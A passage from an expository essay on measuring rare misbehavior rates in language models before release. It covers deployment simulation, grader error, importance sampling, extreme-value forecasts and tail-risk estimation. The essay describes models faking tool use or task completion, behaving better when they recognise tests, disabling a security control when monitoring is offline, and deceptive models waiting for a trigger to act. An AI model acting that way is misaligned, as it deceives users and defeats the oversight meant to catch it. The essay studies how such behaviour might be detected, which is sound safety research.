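OpenAI has tried to solve the first problem by reusing old conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The team takes a random sample of users' messages to a model already in service. For each message, it keeps the conversation up to that point (the prefix), deletes the rest, and has the unreleased candidate model write the next response. AI graders then label each response for known kinds of misbehavior, while a separate audit looks for new kinds. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

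The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. The models were the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out reasoning before they answer. The study tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Some were disallowed content, such as hateful or sexual material, and others were misaligned actions, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. It included only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. It excluded conversations that came from business customers, came through programmers' direct access to the models, or had attached files.

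The forecasts for three of the models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, it improved the simulation, registered new forecasts on April 20, and first looked at the real outcomes on April 21. The team therefore completed its main forecasts after the model was in use but before seeing the real outcomes.

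The researchers tested whether the simulation could predict if a misbehavior would become more or less common with the new model. They compared it with "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, which OpenAI already used in its safety evaluations. Among disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were in extremist content, where the prompts produced no violations from any of the models and so could not show a change. Including smaller changes narrows the gap, with 20 of 27 correct for the simulation and 16 of 27 for Challenging Prompts.

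The team had also registered three hypotheses for GPT-5.4:

- **The simulation would forecast rates better than simply assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.** The results did not support this. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average, with a p-value of 0.66. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this favorable if the two methods were equally good.)
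- **It would forecast rates better than Challenging Prompts.** The April forecasts gave a p-value of 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected an error that had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was, and the p-value rose to 0.047. Williams and colleagues write that this result should not count as confirmation, because they made the correction with the outcomes in view.
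- **No new kind of misaligned behavior would occur at or above about 0.003% of responses.** The audit after release found none, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

The failure of the first hypothesis is less damaging because GPT-5.4 resembled GPT-5.2 in many categories, where assuming no change was a good forecast. In the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation had a smaller error than that assumption in 8. But a company can't know in advance which categories will change.

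The 0.003% in the third hypothesis comes from a calculation much like the zero-failure bound. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice any new behavior that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 sampled conversations, and that there were at most ten such behaviors to find. To keep the overall chance of a miss at 5%, they allowed each behavior a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. That corresponds to an average of 20 appearances in 700,000 conversations, which is 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000. A new misbehavior with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would appear 70 times on average. The weak point is the assumption that the audit would notice any behavior that appeared ten times. The evidence for it is that the same procedure would have caught the one new misalignment known from these deployments, which was fairly common and first appeared in GPT-5.1.

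### How well the forecasts would enforce a limit

The one new misalignment was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this behavior was also the least accurate one for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the graders later found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

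A limit of 1 in 10,000 is 10 per 100,000, so this forecast would have put the model safely under the limit when its real rate was more than three times the limit. In the figures that Williams and colleagues report, the forecast and the later measurement fall on the same side of this limit in 17 of the 20 categories. This forecast is one of the three exceptions. In the second, sexual content involving minors, the forecast was under the limit (7.9 per 100,000) and the real rate was over it (12.3). In the third, false claims to be working in the background, the forecast was over the limit and the real rate was under it.

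Typical errors were much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 and says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A rate near 1 in 10,000 is well above that limit, so it can be tested before release, but only roughly. If a company wanted the true rate to stay below 1 in 10,000 even if the forecast were again too low by a factor of 21, it would need a forecast below about 1 in 210,000, which is rarer than the method can measure.

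A confidence bound would not have revealed the problem. The study drew on about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2. If the forecast for GPT-5.4 used that many regenerated responses, its rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases, and the 95% upper bound would be about 4 per 100,000. The graders later found a rate nine times that bound. The bound accounts for sampling error but assumes that the simulated conversations are like the real ones.

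To test how much the simulated environment contributed to the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses to its own users' messages and compared them with its real responses. The model and the messages were the same, so any difference in rates had to come from the environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated responses through different software from the public product's, and they have since changed this.

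These rates are also per response, whereas claim (a) is per conversation. If a conversation has ten responses, the company would have to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 responses to be sure of meeting its limit. Showing that takes about 300,000 responses with no misbehavior.

An assistant that carries out tasks on users' computers is harder to simulate than a chatbot, because its next step depends on files, programs and websites that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has another model simulate the tools' responses, using the original session, a copy of the code at the time and records of similar tool calls. OpenAI tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees. A judging model compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to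 pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time, about as often as chance, when the simulator had all of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts made by simulating such internal coding work, so the method has moved from research into release decisions.

Outsiders can't repeat most of this because they don't have the private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. With an error that size, outsiders could notice a misbehavior rate of 1 in 1,000 where a developer has claimed 1 in 10,000, but they couldn't dispute a claim that is off by a factor of two.

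### Grader error at low rates

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of conversations, so a test of claim (a) depends on an automated grader. The grader's mistakes distort the result more when the misbehavior is rare. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the grader examines a million conversations. A hundred contain the misbehavior, and the grader catches 90 of them. It also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, which adds about 1,000 false alarms. Only 8% of the 1,090 flagged conversations are real cases. Counting every flagged conversation as misbehavior would give a rate of 1 in 917, about eleven times the true rate.

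A perfectly safe model would have produced 1,000 flags. The team could detect the extra 90 flags from real cases if it knew the false-alarm rate exactly, but an increase in that rate from 0.1% to 0.11% would add about as many. The new model could easily cause such an increase just by writing in a different style from the old one.

The usual remedy for false alarms is to have people read the conversations the grader flags. A test of 30,000 conversations would produce about 30 false alarms, which one person could check in about a day. Missed cases are a worse problem, because nobody reads the conversations the grader passes. If the grader misses one real case in ten, a clean result on 30,000 conversations supports a bound of only 1.1 in 10,000. If it misses half, the team needs 60,000 conversations to reach the original bound. Measuring the share of missed cases requires real ones, which are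 scarce when the misbehavior is rare. In its work on cheating by AI models, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) revised its automated monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on examples of cheating that people had identified, but still treated the resulting counts as lower bounds.

OpenAI's figures limit how common false alarms can be. Every false alarm is also a flag, so a grader's false-alarm rate can't be much higher than the total rate at which it flags responses. For GPT-5.4, the graders flagged only 2.2 responses per 100,000 for stating in the reasoning that the model was being evaluated, so the false-alarm rate in that category was far below 0.1%. The figures put no similar limit on missed cases. Agreement between the forecasts and later measurements doesn't show how many cases were missed, because the same graders produced both. If a grader misses half of all cases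 before release and half afterward, the forecast will look accurate even though both figures are half the true rate.

Several of OpenAI's graders rely on the model's written reasoning, because a response that deceives the user may look fine by itself. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening in the newest models.

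### Traffic that changes and trials that repeat

A measured rate applies to the mix of conversations in the test. Suppose the assistant misbehaves only in conversations where it has administrator rights over a computer, and in 1 in 1,000 of those. If such conversations make up 2% of the test, the overall rate is 1 in 50,000, which is under the limit. If the company then launches a feature that raises their share to 20%, the rate becomes 1 in 5,000, even though the model has not changed. A test of 30,000 conversations that found no misbehavior would have included only 600 of these conversations, enough to support a bound of 1 in 200 for them. It is therefore worth sampling the riskiest kinds of use more heavily and reporting their results separately.

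Such shifts are common. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week within one deployment than between one model and the next, though changes to the instructions OpenAI gives its models may explain part of this. The researchers had drawn their prefixes from a long period to cover seasonal changes, but later concluded that the most recent conversations might have worked better. Old conversations also can't show how people will use an ability the old model lacked.

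The zero-failure formula further assumes that each conversation is a separate trial. A team might instead write 300 test prompts and run each one 100 times. If the prompt alone decides whether the model misbehaves, the 30,000 runs contain only 300 independent results, and a clean record supports a bound of about 1 in 100. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when many conversations come from one customer's automated script. (Dependence between failures matters even more when one adds up risks across a whole deployment.)

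### Models that recognize tests

Models can often tell a test from real use, and a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test will have a measured rate below its real one. In the extreme case, the model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 99% of the test conversations, then only 300 of 30,000 give any information about its behavior in real use, and the bound is again about 1 in 100.

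The 99% figure is realistic for conventional tests. The OpenAI researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the records from six groups of conventional tests as evaluations, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations.

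These percentages measure what the model can recognize when asked. The researchers also looked for signs of suspicion in its reasoning. In a set of tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend), GPT-5.2 wrote that it was in an alignment test in 27% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. It reasoned about how people were overseeing it in 62% of the scheming tests, but in only about 0.1% of real and simulated conversations.

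A little suspicion in a simulation does no harm if real users' messages cause just as much, because the model will then behave the same way in both. Comparable rates are therefore good evidence for the method. But a model could be equally suspicious of both on average and still react to some detail that occurs only in simulations. The researchers' direct comparison of real and simulated coding sessions is a better check for this, although it shows only that one judging model, GPT-5.4, couldn't tell the real sessions from the simulated ones.

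### Misbehavior that waits for an opportunity

Even a perfect simulation of ordinary use can miss a model that misbehaves only when a rare opportunity arises. Suppose the assistant disables a security control only when it finds the company's monitoring offline, which happens in one conversation in a million. A test of 30,000 conversations has a 97% chance of containing no such opportunity. Williams and colleagues similarly note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Their simulation also replaces only one response at a time, so it would not show a plan that the model carries out over many steps.

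In this example claim (a) is true, since the misbehavior rate is far below 1 in 10,000. But with a million conversations a day, the assistant would still disable a control about once a day, always when nobody was watching. A company can therefore pass a properly run test of claim (a) and know very little about claim (c). This is why developers also run tests that deliberately create the opportunity to misbehave. Statistical methods can also estimate rates too low to measure by direct sampling.

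### One in a billion per hour

Engineers faced the limits of this kind of testing long before AI assistants existed. Aviation rules required some computer systems in civil aircraft to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that no available method could show that complex software met such a requirement before it went into service. By the zero-failure formula, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion per hour takes three billion hours of operation without failure, or about 342,000 years for a single copy.

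The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli independently reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software does not wear out, and a program is in one sense either correct or incorrect. They could still treat failures as random because inputs arrive unpredictably and a flaw causes a failure only when certain inputs trigger it. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, they calculated an expected wait of 1.14 million years for one failure. Running 10,000 copies side by side would reduce that to 114 years.

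They also examined a possible shortcut, in which engineers record how fast reliability improves as they fix bugs, then extend the trend. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input had dropped from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Also, no one could know whether a trend observed at moderate failure rates would hold at rates a trillion times lower.

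Butler and Finelli allowed one exception. A system may take little time to test if it receives few inputs in service and testers can run it much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. This exception partly applies to AI models, because a developer can run huge numbers of conversations in parallel. Ashmore (2014) is less pessimistic about ordinary software, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

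*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which looks back at the two engineers' earlier paper, observes that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. The main doubt is now whether testers can trust the test equipment and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each output was correct. In a test of an AI model, the oracle is the grader. Testing three billion conversations might be feasible one day, but a grader that missed one kind of misbehavior entirely would not detect it in any of them.

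Littlewood and Strigini also reject the idea, which other writers have attributed to them, that testing can never support a claimed rate below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They hold that the limit depends on the system and the evidence, and that a claim should always come with a level of confidence. On that view, claiming a rate below 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence is different from claiming it with 95% confidence, and requires 16,000 more clean conversations.

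Requirements have nevertheless tended to be stricter than the evidence could support. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant needed a failure probability of 1 in 10 million per demand, and by 2011 the requirement for a proposed successor was 1 in a billion. Strigini (2025) recalls that in the 1980s Littlewood used to ask how Airbus had come to claim as fact that its computer-controlled aircraft met their one-in-a-billion requirement. The same question arises for the limit of 1 in 10 million per year that Buhl and colleagues sketched for AI. At a million conversations a day, showing with 95% confidence that a model meets that limit would take about 11 quadrillion clean conversations, or 30 million years of service.

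## Estimating the chance that a given prompt produces the behavior

Claim (b) was that a single response to this prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing the misbehavior. A claim about a single prompt is much easier to investigate, because the model computes the probabilities involved.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities. A setting called the temperature affects the result. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, the token's probability is

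p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the assistant is choosing between two tokens, one that continues a harmless sentence and one that begins a command that switches off the security control. The harmless token scores 7 points higher. At temperature 1, the assistant picks the dangerous token about once in 1,100 tries, and at temperature 0.5, about once in 1.2 million. At temperature 0, which engineers call greedy decoding, it always picks the token with the highest score.

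The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities:

P(response | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × ...

A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.02, 0.1 and 0.05 therefore has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The per-prompt chance is the sum of these products over every response that counts as misbehavior. The weights, the prompt, the settings and the definition of the behavior determine this sum. In practice nobody can calculate it, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^1000 different responses of 200 tokens, and the assistant could misbehave in countless wordings. For an assistant that uses tools, the probabilities also depend on what its files and programs return, so "the prompt" has to include the state of the computer.

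### Whether the computed chance is a propensity

The weights, prompt, settings and sampling software form the kind of repeatable setup that the propensity reading requires. The formula above also guarantees that a language model's computed probabilities are never negative and add up to 1, which avoids a standard complaint about propensities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Christopher Hitchcock asked what investigation could show that propensities have these two properties.

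One objection is that the software usually picks tokens using a pseudorandom generator, whose numbers are determined by a seed. The software divides the range from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths equal the tokens' probabilities, and picks the token whose segment contains the generator's next number. A single-case theory that takes the whole physical situation into account has to include the seed, which makes the propensity 0 or 1. The figure 1 in 10,000 then reflects only our ignorance of the seed.

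This objection is less of a problem for the long-run theory, because its repeatable conditions can leave out the seed. If every run uses a new seed and the generator spreads its numbers evenly, which engineers can test, the setup will produce the misbehavior in about 1 run in 10,000. But if the company mistakenly used one seed for every user, the prompt would produce the misbehavior every time or never, even though the computed chance would still be 1 in 10,000. Claim (b) should therefore say that the seed varies. On either theory, someone who doesn't know the seed should have a credence of 1 in 10,000 that the next run will produce the misbehavior, which is probably all a risk assessment needs.

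Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so each prompt's chance of producing the behavior is either 0 or 1. Researchers can still report a 1 in 10,000 probability of misbehavior, but only if they choose the prompt at random. That probability depends on the source of the prompts as much as on the model.

Paul Humphreys's objection, that propensities can't all be probabilities because they run only forward in time, also bears on these numbers. The standard axioms imply Bayes' theorem, which reverses conditional probabilities of every kind:

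P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B)

One reply, which the encyclopedia credits to Lyon, is that a propensity theorist can instead adopt Alfréd Rényi's axioms, which take conditional probability as basic and don't require every conditional probability to have a reverse. But Lyon argues that there is a wider problem, because all three of the main axiom systems sometimes imply a conditional probability between two events when neither has any tendency to produce the other.

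The objection has little effect on claim (b), because estimating a per-prompt chance only requires the probability of a response given a prompt. It matters when someone reasons backward from an incident to the kind of prompt that produced it. Suppose the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of misbehaving on an ordinary prompt and a 1 in 50 chance on a hostile one. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is hostile, a million prompts produce about 10 incidents from ordinary prompts and 20 from hostile ones, so an incident has a 67% chance of having come from a hostile prompt. If only 1 prompt in 10,000 is hostile, that chance drops to 17%, even though the model is just as likely to misbehave on each kind of prompt as before. It would be a mistake to report this probability as a property of the model, because it also depends on the mix of prompts.

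### Importance sampling

The simplest way to estimate a per-prompt chance is to send the prompt repeatedly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard set of test prompts. They used no jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals). They tested five small models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. Each model responded to every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. An automated judge then labeled the responses.

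| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one greedy response per request would have rated the second and third models as equally safe, and would have missed most of the requests that can produce harm. But the full experiment took more than 15 million responses. Importance sampling can cut that cost. The tester samples from a different model that misbehaves more often, which statisticians call the proposal, and then corrects for the difference. Here is a small example:

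1. The assistant can misbehave on a certain prompt in two ways. Response A has probability 0.00006 and response B has probability 0.00004, so the true per-prompt chance is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The tester doesn't know this.
2. The tester builds a proposal that gives A a probability of 0.10 and B a probability of 0.16.
3. The tester draws 500 responses from the proposal and gets 50 of A, 80 of B and 370 harmless ones.
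4. Each misbehaving response gets a weight, which is its probability under the assistant divided by its probability under the proposal. The weight is 0.0006 for A and 0.00025 for B. Harmless responses count as zero.
5. The tester adds up the weights and divides by 500. The estimate is (50 × 0.0006 + 80 × 0.00025) / 500 = 0.0001.

In symbols, with p for the assistant's probabilities, q for the proposal's, and h(x) equal to 1 if response x is harmful and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k samples is

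(1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i)

The tester does not need to know the true chance, because the fourth step uses only the probabilities of the responses drawn, which both models can compute. In this example, the importance-sampling estimate has a standard error of about 9% of the true value. Direct sampling from the assistant would need about 1.4 million responses to be as precise. With only 500 responses, direct sampling would have a 95% chance of finding no misbehavior, and a single case would give an estimate of 1 in 500.

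The estimate can mislead if the assistant sometimes misbehaves in a way that the proposal rarely does. Suppose the assistant also gives a bad response C with probability 1 in 10,000, but the proposal gives it with probability only 1 in a million. The true chance of misbehavior is now 2 in 10,000. Almost every set of 500 samples will miss C and give an estimate of half the true value. About once in 2,000 attempts, C will turn up with a weight of 100, and the estimate will jump to about 20%. The estimates are unbiased, meaning correct on average, but nearly all of them are too low.

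Angell and colleagues build the proposal by modifying the tested model. They average the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) over a set of safe examples and a set of unsafe ones, and take the difference. Adding a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model writes makes it more likely to comply with harmful requests. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they can blend the token probabilities of the steered and original models, or steer only the first few tokens and let the original model write the rest. An automatic search on a tenth of the requests chooses the combination that should give the least variable estimates.

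This method produced estimates on the order of 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for estimating the chance that a harmless but leading question would lead a model to flatter the user's opinions or make things up.

The comparison is weakest at the level of claim (b). A direct estimate of 1 in 10,000 rests on a single harmful response, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Some of the importance-sampling estimates are far smaller, down to 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, and no direct test could confirm those. An estimate of zero means only that sampling from the proposal produced no harmful responses. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models. The judge's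 mistakes also affect the estimates. The experiments covered single exchanges with models that don't reason before they answer, although the formula extends to longer conversations and to reasoning models.

*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* describes a related shortcut. It measures the failure rate of models interpolated between two others, at points where failures are common, and extrapolates to where they are rare. The extrapolation relies on an empirical relation that may not hold in other settings.

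The most important finding for claim (b) is that the chance depends heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, with no attempt to trick the tested models. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the original wording gave Llama-3.1-8B an estimated chance of 1.3 in 10 million, while the riskiest paraphrase gave 28%, about two million times as much. The highest of 25 estimates will tend to be too high, but direct sampling confirmed that the riskiest paraphrases did produce harmful responses within fewer samples. Claim (b) may therefore be true of one prompt but badly wrong about another that a user would consider the same question.

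### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

When chances vary this much between prompts, a few prompts can account for most of the risk, and a large deployment will probably include riskier prompts than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, try to predict how much riskier those prompts will be. They estimate the chance for each of a few hundred test prompts, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability, and extrapolate from the highest values.

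They first convert each chance p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with the chance, and it spreads out values such as one in a million and one in a billion that would otherwise all sit next to zero. The next step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel family, for which the share of draws above a high value falls exponentially as the value rises. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ, then for high scores

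ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that only 1 prompt in n exceeds is the one for which S(ψ) = 1/n, so

ψ_n = −(ln n + b) / a

Converting ψ_n back to a probability gives a forecast for the riskiest of n prompts. The calculation has a simple form in powers of ten. Suppose that the riskiest of 100 prompts has a chance of 10^−8 and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and on this model it shrinks by another quarter with every further factor of ten:

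| Number of prompts | Forecast chance for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 |

The choice of the Gumbel family rests partly on an analogy with training. Searching through more prompts for a bad one resembles a longer optimization, and when developers train a model with more computation, its average error (also the logarithm of a probability) falls along a similar curve.

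Jones and colleagues tested the method on two groups of behaviors. For the first, an AI model without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics, and the researchers measured the chance that Claude models would give useful instructions. They mostly approximated this with the probability of one fixed sentence containing the key fact, which a model can compute in a single pass. This proxy misses other wordings of that fact. For the second group, they wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for an assistant, covering different jobs and personalities, and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

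For the dangerous topics, forecasts of the highest chance were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by 2.4 powers of ten, or a factor of 250. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, rising to 86% for forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on tests of 900. If that 72% and the average of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. Underestimates are the worse error for a safety claim, and the first method underestimated the highest chance 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

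The researchers also forecast the share of prompts whose chance of producing the behavior would exceed a threshold such as 50%, in cases where too few test prompts exceeded it to measure that share directly. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 6 to 7 for the dangerous topics and about 11 for the misaligned answers. Forecasts from the bell curve were off by factors of 2,000 or more. In an experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full responses instead of using the fixed sentence, and the error for the highest chance fell to a factor of about 1.5. That experiment used far fewer prompts, 10,000 for each setting.

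All these results assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same source. Real users change what they ask, and people who want harmful answers adjust their prompts when a model refuses. The fit also uses only ten points, so a different random set of test prompts can shift the line. The largest deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of prompts, but they have not shown that it does.

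A straight-line forecast is also unreliable if the riskiest prompts differ in kind from the rest. Suppose 1 prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that makes the assistant misbehave half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of including no such prompts. The ten highest scores will then come from prompts without the phrase, so the forecast will describe only how risk grows among those.

### Estimates that don't require a bad prompt

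The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, has worked on that harder case. In the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Jacob Hilton of ARC gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. He argues that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising for such cases than methods that only observe its behavior.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* sets the goal of estimating the probability that a model, given a random input from some distribution, triggers a detector for catastrophic actions, even when nobody can find an input that triggers it. One might estimate this from the model's structure. If a catastrophic action required 20 internal features to be active at once, and each was active for 1 input in 100, multiplying the probabilities would give (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. That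 calculation assumes the features are independent. If they were always active together, the probability would be 1 in 100.

ARC wants such estimates to help detect models that pretend to be safe. Such a model will sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity. If it does so once in a trillion inputs, people searching for bad inputs will never see it. But catastrophic actions are complicated, and a harmless model would almost never produce one by accident, so the deceptive model should still be much more likely to produce one. Even a rough estimate could distinguish the two. ARC concedes that the model may be waiting for a particular input that the testers can't produce. Their distribution D would then give that input no weight, and the estimate would miss it.

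The first method that ARC describes models the activations one layer at a time, and ARC considers it fundamentally flawed. For example, a network's first layer might compute a complicated yes-or-no answer from the input, and its second layer might compute the same answer again and output 1 if the two agree. They always agree, so the probability of a 1 is 100%. A method that ignores this connection treats the answers as two independent coin flips and estimates 50%.

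*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared practical methods on small models with one to four layers. The models used greedy decoding, so only the prompt was random, and the methods estimated the probability that a model's top choice would be a particular token. These probabilities ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. One group of methods used importance sampling, which searches for prompts that produce the token and then corrects for how unusual those prompts are. The other group extrapolated from activations. Its main method splits each recorded activation into a part that pushes toward the token and a remainder, then recombines parts from different prompts. With 10,000 prompts, this gives 100 million combinations, some of which may trigger the token even if none of the prompts did. Importance sampling performed better, which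 was a setback for ARC because the activation methods were closer to its own ideas.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) complicates that result. It reports that for the rarest tokens, the search through prompts often finds nothing and returns an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule is infinite for a zero estimate, so they had first adjusted every method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a rule that stays finite and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. When the rule penalized both errors about equally, their own activation method beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more, recombination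 could do better because it tends to overestimate. A company that wants to support a claim of "at most 1 in 10,000" should probably prefer the method that tends to overestimate, but a company deciding which of a hundred prompts to fix first may not.

*Competing with sampling* describes ARC's shift in 2025 toward a more specific goal, outperforming random sampling at understanding what neural networks output. Under the plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, developers would use the result to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimator has to be robust, because training could otherwise lower the estimate without lowering the risk. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director gives about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work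 obsolete. For now, nobody can use these methods to check claim (b) for a commercial assistant.

### RARETRAP

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, published a method in September 2026 that needs no access to the model's internals. They call it RARETRAP. It breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones, each more severe than the last, and multiplies their conditional probabilities:

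P(F) = P(F1) × P(F2 | F1) × ... × P(F | last intermediate event)

The method builds its distribution of prompts from a second language model, usually a small one, called the surrogate. RARETRAP draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve, uses a fixed formula to turn them into 40 points in the space where the surrogate represents tokens, and replaces each point with the nearest token. This procedure doesn't make the prompts meaningful, but it gives each one an exact probability.

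The test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows how the multiplication works. The event was a response of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. RARETRAP started with 1,000 prompts and kept the 100 with the longest responses, all at least 878 tokens. It varied those prompts slightly, accepting a change only if the response still reached 878 tokens, until it had 1,000 such prompts. Repeating this raised the cutoff to 1,719 tokens and then to 8,118. In the last set, 33.5% of the responses reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000, from 3,700 prompts. Direct sampling with the same number of prompts would have produced only one or two such responses.

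Eshra and colleagues tested ten models with public weights and two commercial ones. These are some of the results for long responses, all with prompts from the same surrogate, Qwen3-0.6B:

| Model | Probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning effort) | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% |
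| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high reasoning effort) | 0.034% |

The models with public weights used greedy decoding, so their figures depend only on which prompts come up. The two commercial models sampled at their providers' default settings, so their figures also reflect randomness in the responses. Claude's figure further reflects a safety filter that blocked 73% of the initial prompts. For the models with public weights, the researchers also measured responses that repeat almost endlessly and found similarly wide variation.

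The researchers checked the method against direct sampling in four cases, and the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval each time. They don't claim accuracy for much rarer events, and they note that ties, such as many responses of exactly the same length, can bias the estimates.

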